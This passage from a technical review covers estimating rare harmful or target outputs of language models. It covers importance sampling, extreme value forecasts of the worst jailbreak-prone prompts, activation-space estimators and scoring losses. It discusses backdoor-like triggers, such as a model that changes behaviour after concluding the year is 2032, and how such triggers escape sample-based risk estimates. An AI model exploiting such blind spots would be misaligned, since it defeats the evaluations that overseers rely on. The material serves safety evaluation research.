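In step 3, they first check the weights of all draws and aim for an effective share of only 0.5%. Once a tenth of the draws produce the event, they check only the weights of those draws and aim for 10%. This follows from the variance formula, but the observed weights can look uniform even if the copy almost never produces some kinds of event answer.

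To test the method, Yang and colleagues assembled 319 events from three families on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The answers are 10, 30 or 50 tokens long for GPT-2 and 10 tokens long, not counting the prompt, for Gemma-2.

| Event | Number | Source of the reference probability | Relative error of the reference for the rarest events |
|---|---|---|---|
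| A given token appears | 246 | Model's probabilities for the token, from 1,024,000 answers | 0.7% at 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ (GPT-2), 1.3% at 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ (Gemma-2) |
| Three given tokens appear, in a fixed order or in any order | 10 | Model's probabilities for the last missing token, from 512,000 answers | 7% at 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ (fixed order), 9% at 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ (any order) |
| A profanity classifier's score exceeds a cutoff | 63 | Count of hits in 512,000 answers | 15% at 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ (GPT-2), 18% at 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ (Gemma-2) |

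The reference values for single tokens are so precise because they don't depend on the token ever appearing. At each position, the model computes the probability that the token comes next. Adding these probabilities along an ordinary answer, and stopping if the token appears, gives the probability that the token appears in an answer, on average, because it can appear for the first time at only one position. In a million 50-token answers, the rarest GPT-2 token would appear 0.004 times on average, but every answer contributes up to 50 small probabilities. The estimators under test use only whether the token appeared, not these probabilities.

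The references for three tokens are less precise because an answer contributes only once two of the three are in place. The profanity classifier adds up a fixed value for each token in the answer. Its references come from plain counting, so its events can't be nearly as rare.

### How much it gains

Yang and colleagues count how many draws each method needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference. Plain sampling meets this loose standard with enough draws to expect about three hits. For each length, the table gives the average number of draws for GPT-2 over ten tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷.

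| Tokens in the answer | Draws, Iterative Unalignment | Draws, plain sampling | Gain in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 349 | 8.7 × 10⁷ | 1,750 times |
| 30 | 255 | 7.7 × 10⁷ | 1,660 times |
| 50 | 1,103 | 9.2 × 10⁷ | 949 times |

At 50 tokens, this takes 37 minutes on one graphics processor instead of an estimated 25 days. Gemma-2 needed 1,445 draws for 10-token answers, about four times as many as GPT-2. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary of 256,000 tokens may partly explain this.

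These gains are for very rare events. Training takes the same time however rare the event is, so for more common events it can take longer than plain sampling. The profanity event with the highest cutoff needs 64 draws from GPT-2 after training, compared with 34,858 for plain sampling. But at the measured speeds, training takes 213 seconds, while the 34,858 draws take about 160 seconds.

Events with three tokens were harder. For the rarest event whose tokens had to appear in a fixed order, Iterative Unalignment needed 2,090 times fewer draws than plain sampling and 35 times less computing time, including training. For the rarest event whose tokens could appear in any order, it needed 196 times fewer draws and 11 times less computing time. Three tokens can appear in six different orders, and the proposal has to make all of them more likely by similar factors.

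Yang and colleagues also tested the third premise directly by training two simpler proposals with the same signal and penalty. One adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, and the other adds a fixed number to each token's logit, which is about as close as a language model comes to shifting a Gaussian mean. Both lost more of their advantage than the full method did as the accuracy requirement tightened. When the team chose the same kinds of shift with the cross-entropy method, they got large gains on some 10-token problems but no measurable gain on 50-token answers.

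A fixed shift probably fails because a token's original probability varies so much with its context. Suppose the probability is 10⁻⁹ after most openings but 10⁻³ after a few. A shift that multiplies 10⁻⁹ by 10⁸ raises it to about 0.1, but 10⁻³ can grow at most a thousandfold because a probability can't exceed 1. Answers with the few openings that favour the token then have weights about 100,000 times larger than the rest.

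All of this assumes the second premise holds, since the token's own log-probability is a nearly ideal signal. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose such signals to isolate the problem of learning a proposal. The answers are also short. An agent's run can take thousands of tokens, and results at 50 tokens are limited evidence that the weights would stay roughly equal over a run that long.

### A comparison with the random walk

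Yang and colleagues also ran Dorman and colleagues' method on five of their single-token events, using GPT-2 and 10-token answers. They allowed it 128,000 answers per event and, by their accounting, 1.38 times the computing time of Iterative Unalignment.

For a token with probability 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, both methods came within 3% of the reference. For one with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, both estimates were about 35% too low. For the other three tokens, with probabilities from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, the random walk never found the event and returned zero, while Iterative Unalignment stayed within 40% of the reference. Yang and colleagues conclude that isolated events are hard to reach by making small changes to existing answers.

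Their settings may partly explain this. The guiding score was the token's log-probability averaged over ten positions, and the strongest bias was exp(S). If a new ending makes the token ten times as likely at one position, the answer's weight in the walk rises by only 26%. With this mild bias, the walk made the two tokens it found only 1.7 and 5.8 times as common as in ordinary answers, while Iterative Unalignment made them about 1,000 and 15,000 times as common. Yang and colleagues used the same untuned bias values for every event, so a stronger bias might have found the rarer tokens. Dorman and colleagues had also designed their experiments for continuous scores, and they did not make this comparison themselves.

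### From one prompt to a whole deployment

Even a perfect estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording. The risk in deployment therefore depends heavily on the most dangerous prompts that users write.

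Jones and colleagues try to forecast how dangerous those prompts will be. For each prompt in a small test set, they compute the probability that it leads to the bad behaviour. They then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to the highest one in a much larger set. Write Q(n) for the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Their forecast assumes that for large n

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

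with constants C and k that they fit to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set.

For example, suppose Q is 10⁻¹⁰ for one prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁸ for one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent by 0.8, so the forecast is 10⁻⁶·⁴ for one in 10,000 and 10⁻⁵·¹ for one in 100,000.

The formula comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type for the score −log(−log p), where p is a prompt's probability of causing the behaviour. They also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

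They tested the forecasts on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts, was too low 72% of the time. In most of the experiments, p was the model's probability of writing one particular harmful text, which takes a single pass to compute. Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling instead to estimate the probability of any harmful answer.

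The assumption about the tail fails if the worst prompts differ in kind from the rest. Suppose a trigger phrase appears in one prompt in 50,000 and always causes the behaviour. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of not containing it, in which case the forecast in the example would still be 10⁻⁵·¹ for one prompt in 100,000. But a deployment with 100,000 prompts has an 86% chance of including the phrase. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which prompts are included.

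Angell and colleagues used 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the chance that the worst request in a larger set would exceed a given level of risk. The predictions agreed well with the other 70%. They split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request with rewordings in the 70% also had some in the 30%. The test therefore measures how well the forecasts carry over to new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting for new requests.

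## Design points in a language model's activation space

Strings of tokens have no natural distance from an origin, but a language model converts every string into continuous vectors before it predicts the next token. A search for design points could therefore use the last of these vectors instead of the tokens. In that space, the failures form a convex region with flat sides, which is simpler than the failure region of most engineering test functions.

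### The acceptance region

In the models of Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the vector v just before the output layer has 512 coordinates. The output layer stores a vector w_j for every token j, and the logit of token j is the product v · w_j. The target token t is therefore the top prediction when

v · (w_t − w_j) > 0 for every other token j.

Each of these inequalities restricts v to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat surface. A vocabulary of 48,262 tokens gives 48,261 inequalities. Wu and Hilton call the set of activations that satisfy them all the acceptance region. An intersection of half-spaces is convex, so if two activations produce the target, every activation on the straight line between them does too. If the output layer also adds a constant to each logit, the surfaces shift but stay flat.

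In the usual engineering problem, the input distribution is known and the failure region must be found. In a language model's activation space, the output layer's weights determine the failure region for a target token, so it can be found without running the model. The unknown is instead the distribution of the activations, which depends on the rest of the network.

### The shortest accepting vector

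The distance to a failure region indicates how probable the failure is only if it is measured in suitable units, such as standard deviations. Parulekar and Liu found that a few coordinates of the activations in these models vary far more than the others. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and another 0.1. The model outputs one token when the first coordinate rises 20 above its mean, and a different token when the second rises 0.5 above its mean. The second token's region is 40 times nearer, but it is five standard deviations away instead of two. If the coordinates are Gaussian, the second token's probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.023 for the first.

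Whitening puts all directions on the same scale. It subtracts the mean activation μ and then applies a linear map that leaves the coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1:

u = A⁻¹(v − μ), where AAᵀ is the covariance matrix of the activations.

A linear map turns half-spaces into half-spaces, so the acceptance region is still convex after whitening. Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) then looks for the shortest whitened vector that produces the target:

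minimise |u| subject to u lying in the acceptance region.

If the activations are Gaussian, the whitened coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, so the whitened space is standard normal space. The shortest accepting vector is then the design point for a limit-state function equal to the negative of the logit margin. Wu and Hilton describe this vector as the most likely activation under a Gaussian distribution, given that the model outputs the target. Neither they nor Parulekar and Liu mention design points or FORM, so calling the vector a design point is an inference, but it follows directly from the definitions.

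Convexity avoids two problems that engineers have with design points. A convex region has exactly one point nearest the origin, so a single target token, unlike the four-branch function, can't have several design points, and a search can't get stuck at a point that is only locally nearest. An event such as "the model outputs one of these ten tokens" can have ten design points, but a model has only one top prediction at a time, so one can estimate the ten probabilities separately and add them.

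The search still has to handle 48,261 constraints. Parulekar and Liu found that the public code for the search treated some satisfied constraints near the boundary as violated. Correcting this mistake improved QLD's results.

Because the acceptance region is convex, it lies entirely on the far side of the flat surface through the design point. If the activations are Gaussian, FORM's estimate Φ(−β) can therefore overestimate the probability of a rare target but never underestimate it.

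But the overestimate can be enormous. Suppose the model outputs the target token only if nine of the whitened coordinates each exceed 1.28, and each does so with probability 0.1. The true probability is then 10⁻⁹. The design point is at distance 3.84, so FORM gives 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 60,000 times too high. With so many competing tokens, an acceptance region may well have such a corner. QLD uses the design point only for its direction and estimates the probability in another way.

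### A Gaussian fit to the margin

Wu and Hilton's simplest estimator, their Gaussian baseline, extrapolates from the logit margin alone, without using the geometry. If the margin has mean m and standard deviation s on ordinary random inputs, the estimate is Φ(m/s). For a rare target, m is negative. If m = −10 and s = 2, the estimate is Φ(−5), or about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

Engineers once defined the reliability index in the same way, as the mean of g divided by its standard deviation. They abandoned this definition because rewriting g could change the index without changing which inputs fail.

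The estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the fit. If s is 1.8 instead of 2, the estimate falls by a factor of about 20, to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. The margin may also not be Gaussian, even if the activations are, because it subtracts the highest of 48,261 other logits, and the highest of many Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian.

### Recombining two components

QLD uses the Gaussian assumption to choose a direction, then relies on the activations it has actually observed:

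1. Run the model on n random inputs and whiten the resulting activations.
2. Find the shortest accepting vector for the target token.
3. Split each activation into a component a along that vector and a remainder b at right angles to it.
4. Pair every a with every b and report the fraction of the n² combinations that lie in the acceptance region.

With n = 65,536, this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, exactly as many as the real inputs Wu and Hilton used for their reference probabilities. QLD doesn't have to check each one because the acceptance region is convex, so for a fixed b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval. After sorting the values of a, a computer can quickly count how many fall in each interval.

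How much QLD helps depends on how the two components, a and b, affect the output. Wu and Hilton consider two extremes. If a alone determines whether the model outputs the target, QLD needs about p⁻¹ samples, as plain sampling does, because combining a with a new b never changes the outcome. If the target requires both a favourable a and a favourable b, each with probability √p, about p^(−1/2) samples are enough to find both. For p = 10⁻⁹, that is about 32,000 samples instead of a billion.

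Even in the balanced case, 4.3 billion combinations give a much less precise estimate than 4.3 billion independent samples. At p = 10⁻⁹, a set of 65,536 activations contains on average only 2.1 favourable values of a and 2.1 of b. The relative error is about 110%, compared with 48% for independent samples. In 24% of runs, at least one component has no favourable values, so the estimate is zero.

At the first extreme, the acceptance region has a flat boundary, the design point gives the direction perpendicular to it, and only a matters. FORM is then exact for Gaussian activations, while QLD has no advantage over plain sampling. QLD improves on plain sampling only when the region has corners or curves that make b matter, and FORM is inaccurate in those cases. Parulekar and Liu report that QLD avoids zero estimates even for very rare targets. If a alone decided the output, QLD would return zero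 for nearly all of the rarest targets, so the acceptance regions in the benchmark must be far from flat where their shape affects the estimate.

Splitting an activation into more than two parts could save even more samples. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires 20 features of a network to be active at once. If each is active with probability 1/100 and they are independent, the probability of the catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰. A few thousand samples would be enough to estimate how often each feature is active, but the estimate for the catastrophe would depend entirely on the features being independent.

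### Uncorrelated is not independent

QLD has the same weakness with two components. Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, which implies independence if the activations are Gaussian but not in general.

Correlation is a poor measure of dependence between rare events. Suppose that a and b are each favourable on one input in 1,000, and that the target requires both. QLD would estimate the target's probability as 10⁻⁶. The table shows how far the true probability could be from this estimate while the correlation between the two conditions stays close to zero.

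| How often both are favourable | Correlation | QLD's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −0.001 | 10⁻⁶ |
| One input in a million | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |
| One input in 100,000 | 0.009 | 10⁻⁶, ten times too low |

The first row could arise if the rare strings that favour the target also favour a rival token. QLD would then combine a from one of these strings with b from another string, in which the rival is weak, and count a success that never happens in the model. Parulekar and Liu find that QLD tends to overestimate, and that the bias grows as the targets become rarer.

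Wu and Hilton also found that QLD's accuracy plateaus as the number of samples grows. If a and b were independent, more samples would keep reducing the error. A plateau would be expected if they are not independent, because extra samples then give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

In the comparison, QLD was more accurate overall than the Gaussian baseline but less accurate than the two input searches, ITGIS and MHIS. So the observed activations do contain information about the tail, but QLD loses some of it when extrapolating from them.

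### Splitting on a fitted distribution

Parulekar and Liu replace the recombination with splitting. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), fits an explicit distribution to the activations and estimates how much of its probability lies in the acceptance region.

They take the activations one step earlier, before LayerNorm, where a sampler can move freely. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of an activation's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Up to a learned rescaling, this gives all activations the same length, so they lie on a sphere that a freely moving sampler would leave.

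The boundaries stay flat after the move if LayerNorm only centres and divides and the output layer adds no constants, because dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest. Constants added in either place can bend the boundaries. Splitting only has to compute the margin, so it doesn't need flat boundaries.

The fitted distribution treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped like a Gaussian but has much heavier tails. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 6 with probability 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. For this Student-t variable with scale 1, the probability is 9.2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly a million times as high.

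GA-AMLS then applies splitting to the logit margin, starting from 2,000 whitened activations of ordinary random inputs. At each level, it keeps the 40% with the highest margins, copies them at random until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy 900 times without letting its margin fall below that level's threshold. The last threshold is zero.

To estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹, GA-AMLS needs about 23 levels and about 40 million evaluations of the output layer. It runs the full model only on the 65,536 inputs used for the fit, and it reuses them for every target token. Even so, GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per target, and three to seven times as long as the input searches.

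The moves use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which proposes

u′ = u + h · ∇log π(u) + √(2h) · ξ,

where π is the fitted density, h is the step size and ξ is Gaussian noise. Despite the method's name, the gradient doesn't point towards the target token. It points towards more typical activations, while the rising thresholds push the sample towards the target. The pull depends on the tails of π. For a coordinate at 6, the gradient is −6 under a Gaussian density but only −0.88 under the Student-t density, so unusual activations survive more easily.

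While tuning the method, Parulekar and Liu compared these moves with an ordinary random walk. They used targets with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, which are large enough to check by plain sampling. The best random walk had a median loss 2.1 times higher, even with twice as many steps.

### Heavy tails and distance

The shape of the tails mattered more. In the same tuning runs, a Gaussian fit had a median loss 5.12 times higher than a matching Student-t fit. Parulekar and Liu also used the two-layer model to test fits with different tails on 12 targets from each of three input distributions. They counted how often the estimate was at least a thousand times too low. For inputs made of hexadecimal characters, the counts work out as follows.

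| Fitted distribution | Targets underestimated at least a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0 of 12 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1 of 12 |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 of 12 |
| Gaussian | 11 of 12 |

The tails made little difference for the other two input distributions, one of English words and one of Python tokens that end in a colon. The Gaussian assumption behind the design point therefore does more harm for some kinds of input than for others.

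Heavy tails in each coordinate also mean that the failure point nearest the origin may not be the most probable one. The points (6, 0) and (4.24, 4.24) are both at distance 6 from the origin and have the same density in standard normal space. If both coordinates follow independent Student-t distributions with five degrees of freedom, the density is 17 times higher at (6, 0) than at (4.24, 4.24), because an extreme value in one coordinate is more likely than moderately large values in several.

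If the whitened coordinates are modeled as independent Student-t variables, the estimate depends on which whitening matrix A is used. Many matrices whiten the same activations, and their results differ by a rotation. A rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of independent standard Gaussian coordinates, but it does change a product of Student-t distributions. The order of the vocabulary has a similar but stronger effect when Gaussian variables generate tokens.

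A joint Student-t distribution avoids this. It allows all the coordinates to be large together, and its density depends only on the distance from the origin, so the nearest failure is again the most probable. When Parulekar and Liu tried it with five degrees of freedom on the same 12 hexadecimal targets, the one severe underestimate disappeared. An improvement on a single target is weak evidence, but it suggests that the engineering concept of a design point might still apply without Gaussian tails.

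### How large the errors are

The table gives Parulekar and Liu's losses, averaged over the eight input distributions, and uses their corrected version of QLD. The loss treats overestimates and underestimates about equally. Overestimating every target by a factor of 10 would give a loss of 3, by a factor of 100 a loss of 16, and by a factor of 1,000 a loss of 59.

| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
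|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Both methods that work with activations do much better than the input searches in Parulekar and Liu's results, whereas Wu and Hilton ranked QLD below the input searches. The results differ mainly because the input searches often return zero, which Wu and Hilton corrected before scoring and Parulekar and Liu did not. A loss that penalizes underestimates more heavily also puts QLD ahead of GA-AMLS.

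GA-AMLS and QLD are nearly tied on the two-layer model because of the hexadecimal inputs, on which GA-AMLS has a loss of 273. Averaged over the other seven distributions, its loss is 19 and QLD's is 52.

The gap between QLD and GA-AMLS is widest for the rarest targets, which appeared 5 to 20 times in the reference samples. On the one-layer model, QLD's average loss for these targets is 139, equivalent to overestimating each by a factor of about 5,000. GA-AMLS's is 18, equivalent to a factor of about 120. The loss favours GA-AMLS somewhat because it caps the penalty for estimates that are far too low, at between 33 and 69 for these targets. But on all three models, GA-AMLS also has a lower average squared error on a logarithmic scale, a measure with no such cap. For the most common targets, QLD is better on the two larger models.

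Repeating GA-AMLS doesn't reveal its errors. Across five runs on the same target, its estimates typically varied by a factor of 1.3 or less, but across targets its error varied by a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the inputs. QLD's error varied across targets by a factor of 4 to 63, and its estimates were typically too high. GA-AMLS's moves also appear to explore each level well, since the margins of points roughly a dozen steps apart are nearly unrelated and each level has 900 steps. Parulekar and Liu therefore attribute the worst underestimates to the fitted distribution. More samples would only bring the estimate closer to the probability under that wrong distribution, whereas in Breitung's counterexamples to subset simulation they would eventually have corrected the answer.

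### Activations that match no text

A finite set of token strings can produce only a finite set of activations, so any smooth distribution over activations gives probability to some that no string can produce. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the extreme activations their sampler finds may not correspond to any string, and call this a fundamental limitation of methods that work in activation space, including QLD. Fitting the distribution to real activations keeps samples near typical ones, but the acceptance region of a rare target lies far from typical activations.

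The attainable activations are also very sparse. There are about 4 × 10¹⁵⁴ strings of 33 tokens, but a 512-dimensional grid with only two points along each axis has about 10¹⁵⁴ points. An acceptance region can therefore easily have a positive probability under the fit but contain no attainable activation.

Suppose that each of 33 tokens adds 1 to a quantity with probability 1/2 and adds nothing otherwise, and that the model outputs the target only if the total exceeds 33, which is impossible. The total has mean 16.5 and standard deviation 2.87, so a Gaussian fit gives a probability of 4.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is well within the benchmark's range. Heavier tails prevent some severe underestimates, but they would make this overestimate worse. A Student-t curve with five degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.87 would give about 10⁻³.

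Even when attainable activations are sparse, a smooth fit can be accurate where many of them lie close together. For example, the true probability that the total exceeds 20 is 8%. The same Gaussian fit gives 11%, or 8% when the tail is measured from 20.5 because the total is a whole number. A smooth fit fails at the edge of what the inputs can produce, and a very rare output may come from there.

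Engineers who fit a smooth distribution to measured loads can also draw extreme values that no real structure would meet. In a test problem, however, the smooth distribution is part of the problem's definition, so every point in the failure region counts toward the failure probability. For a language model, the probability is defined over strings, and the smooth distribution is only a tool for estimating it.

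### A trigger outside the fit

An isolated trigger causes the opposite error. Suppose the output of the single unit that detects the three-token trigger moves the activation into the acceptance region. The trigger has probability 10⁻⁹, so a sample of 65,536 strings will almost certainly not contain it.

Deleting the unit makes the target impossible if nothing else produces it. The output layer stays the same, and so does every activation in a sample without the trigger. QLD and GA-AMLS use only that layer and those activations, so with the same random numbers they return the same estimate for both models, even though the true probability is 10⁻⁹ with the unit and zero without it. No choice of tails can fix this, because the models differ only in earlier layers that neither method uses.

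Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. Its ordinary activations might show signs that it is checking the date, which an estimator could use. But if the check leaves no trace in the activations until it succeeds, a distribution fitted to ordinary activations contains no information about it.

The Alignment Research Center raises a similar concern about learning a network's features from samples, which are unlikely to include any catastrophic inputs. It proposes computing the distribution of the activations from the weights instead, one layer at a time. The simplest version starts with a Gaussian distribution and, after each layer, replaces the result with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. This is an approximation because a nonlinear layer generally doesn't turn a Gaussian into another Gaussian. A more elaborate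 version describes each layer as a sum of independent features. It could in principle detect events that no sample contains, but it may still favour features that explain typical behaviour over those that matter in the tail. At the time of writing, the Center's experiments with this approach had not beaten importance sampling.

The acceptance region also describes only a single prediction. A harmful answer consists of many tokens, each with its own activation, and there is no reason to expect the set of harmful answers to be convex. All published results for QLD and GA-AMLS are for single target tokens in models with one, two or four layers. Parulekar and Liu note that nobody has tested whether their Student-t fit remains adequate in modern-sized models.

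## Reference values, error measures and compute budgets

The argument for borrowing the engineers' test problems also depends on the evaluator knowing the true probability far more precisely than any of the estimates under test. For language models, this is possible for some events but not for others that are just as rare. This affects all scoring, because every error measure compares an estimate with a reference probability.

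### How precise the references are

The reference probability for the four-branch function at threshold −4 is 5.596 × 10⁻⁹, with a relative error of about 0.04%. Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁵ evaluations to be that precise, but the simple formulas for the failure boundaries confirm the value.

Wu and Hilton had no such formulas and used plain sampling, so the precision of each reference value depends on the expected number of hits among their 2³² samples. Yang and colleagues obtained much better reference values for events nearly as rare.

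| Event | Probability | Expected hits in the reference sample | Relative error of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-branch function, threshold −4 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ | | 0.04% |
| Target token is the top prediction | 10⁻⁵ | 43,000 | 0.5% |
| Target token is the top prediction | 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% |
| Target token is the top prediction | 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% |
| Token appears in a 50-token answer from GPT-2 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.004 | 0.7% |

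The reference values are accurate enough to judge estimates for target tokens with probabilities near 10⁻⁵, but not near 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻⁹ the reference has an error of 48%, which is too large to tell whether an estimate is within 10% of the true probability. Reducing the error to 10% would take 10¹¹ samples for each pair of model and input distribution, 23 times as many as Wu and Hilton drew.

The last row is much better because Yang and colleagues summed the model's probabilities for the token instead of counting hits. Wu and Hilton's models always return their top prediction, so each input either produces the target or contributes nothing.

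Their rarest references are also slightly too high on average. A target qualified for the benchmark only if its reference was at least 10⁻⁹, which required at least five hits. A token with a true probability of 10⁻⁹ gets five or more hits 43% of the time, and its reference is then 45% too high on average. An accurate estimate for such a token will therefore look a little too low.

Brute-force references therefore carry over to language models, but whoever publishes them has to give an error for each target. Engineers can usually ignore this error in reliability benchmarks.

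### Leaving out the noisiest targets

Parulekar and Liu checked whether noisy references had affected their comparison of QLD and GA-AMLS. QLD recombines parts of a model's observed activations, and GA-AMLS applies splitting to a distribution fitted to those activations. The researchers repeated the comparison twice, first with only the targets that had at least 20 hits in the reference sample, then with only those that had at least 50. The remaining references have relative errors of at most 22% and 14%, respectively. The first filter removes 1,310 of the 5,926 targets.

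The table gives the average losses calculated from their results for each range of hit counts. It uses the version of their loss that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, and it gives every target the same weight. Averaging over the eight input distributions instead gives more weight to the hexadecimal inputs, which have fewer targets on the two larger models and on which GA-AMLS does badly. The loss of GA-AMLS for all targets then rises from 40 to 51 on the two-layer model, close to QLD's 54, and from 21 to 28 on the four-layer model.

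| | All targets | At least 20 hits | At least 50 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, QLD | 67 | 45 | 37 |
| 1 layer, GA-AMLS | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 layers, QLD | 53 | 38 | 31 |
| 2 layers, GA-AMLS | 40 | 45 | 51 |
| 4 layers, QLD | 47 | 34 | 27 |
| 4 layers, GA-AMLS | 21 | 22 | 23 |

On the two-layer model, the filter reverses the ranking. It removes the rarest targets, which QLD overestimates most. Noise in the references is probably not the main reason for the reversal. Even for the rarest targets, its standard deviation is only about 0.19 on a log₁₀ scale, while the estimators' errors vary across targets with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1.

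Among targets with 50 to 200 hits, whose reference values are fairly reliable, GA-AMLS still has the lower loss on all three models. QLD has the lower loss only on the two larger models, and only for targets with at least 2,000 hits (probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷). A single average over all targets hides this, so it is better to report losses separately for each range of probabilities.

### Errors in the reliability index

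Engineers often report the error in the reliability index β instead of in the probability, partly because design standards set their safety targets in terms of β. A small error in β can be a large error in probability. At β = 6, the failure probability is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If a method returns 5.7, which is 5% too low, the estimated probability is 6.0 × 10⁻⁹, about six times too high. At β = 3, the same percentage error changes the probability by a factor of only 1.6.

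A small relative error δ in β changes the probability by a factor of about exp(δβ²), so a fixed tolerance in β allows a larger relative error in the probability as failures become rarer. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a factor of six can mean fifteen incidents a day instead of two or three. For language models, errors in β are therefore useful only after conversion to a ratio of probabilities, and a probability estimate of zero has no finite β.

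### Itakura–Saito loss

Wu and Hilton scored their estimators with a loss that depends only on the ratio between the reference probability p and the estimate p̂:

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

If the estimate is ten times too low, p/p̂ is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. If it is ten times too high, the loss is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. The gap widens for larger errors, with a loss of 94 for an estimate a hundred times too low and 3.6 for one a hundred times too high. A given ratio produces the same loss at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹, so the more common targets don't dominate the average.

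Itakura–Saito loss is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a method minimizes its expected loss by reporting the expected value of the probability. If the evidence makes 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ equally likely, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is their average, 5.05 × 10⁻⁷, which is also the right number for predicting how many incidents will occur. Expected squared error on a logarithmic scale, which Wu and Hilton report as a check, is lowest for an estimate of 10⁻⁷, about five times smaller.

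The loss is infinite if the estimate is zero, and the two methods that search for inputs, ITGIS and MHIS, often return zero for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced every estimate x with

a·xᶜ + b,

and chose a, b and c to minimise the loss, with a separate fit for each method and input distribution. The constant b turns each zero into a positive number. They scored each target with parameters fitted to the other targets, so no target's answer influenced its own correction. But the fit still requires the true probabilities of up to 255 other rare targets, and nobody has those when estimating the risk of a new model.

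The correction can also give a worthless method a respectable score. It would turn a method that always returned zero into one that returned a well-chosen constant, and the best constant scores 2.49 on the one-layer model, compared with 1.70 for QLD. The correction also removes the error when all of a method's estimates are too high by the same factor. The corrected scores therefore measure how much information the estimates contain, not how close they are to the truth. Itakura–Saito loss is sound for estimates above zero, but the corrected scores don't show how a method would perform in practice.

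### A loss that stays finite at zero

Parulekar and Liu's alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, needs no correction. For a single target it is

p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The integral runs from the true probability to the estimate. At each point t, the integrand is the distance from t to the true probability, multiplied by a weight that grows as t approaches zero. The factor in front of the integral makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability.

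The exponent α sets how heavily overestimates are penalized relative to underestimates. With ε = 0, α = 1.5 gives a tenfold overestimate the same penalty as a tenfold underestimate, and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. A positive ε keeps the weight finite when the estimate is zero, so the penalty is large but finite. The true probabilities are used only to score the estimates.

The table compares several measures for a target with probability 10⁻⁹. The Shifted-Power Bregman column uses α = 1.5 and Parulekar and Liu's value of ε, 3.5 × 10⁻¹².

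| Estimate | Error in β | Itakura–Saito | Shifted-Power Bregman | Squared relative error | Error in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times too high | 21% | 5.9 | 59 | 998,001 | 3 |
| 10 times too high | 6.4% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 81 | 1 |
| 10 times too low | 6.1% | 6.7 | 2.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 1,000 times too low | 17% | 992 | 26 | 0.998 | 3 |
| Zero | infinite | infinite | 30 | 1 | infinite |

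The positive ε distorts the loss somewhat. At a true probability of 10⁻⁹, the penalties for tenfold overestimates and underestimates balance, but the penalty for a thousandfold underestimate is less than half that for a thousandfold overestimate. An estimate of zero has a loss of 30 at a true probability of 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 at 10⁻⁵, so the score of a method that often returns zero depends heavily on ε. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the losses of the input searches fell steeply as ε grew. At α = 1.5, the comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD stayed the same across that range.

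### The penalty decides the ranking

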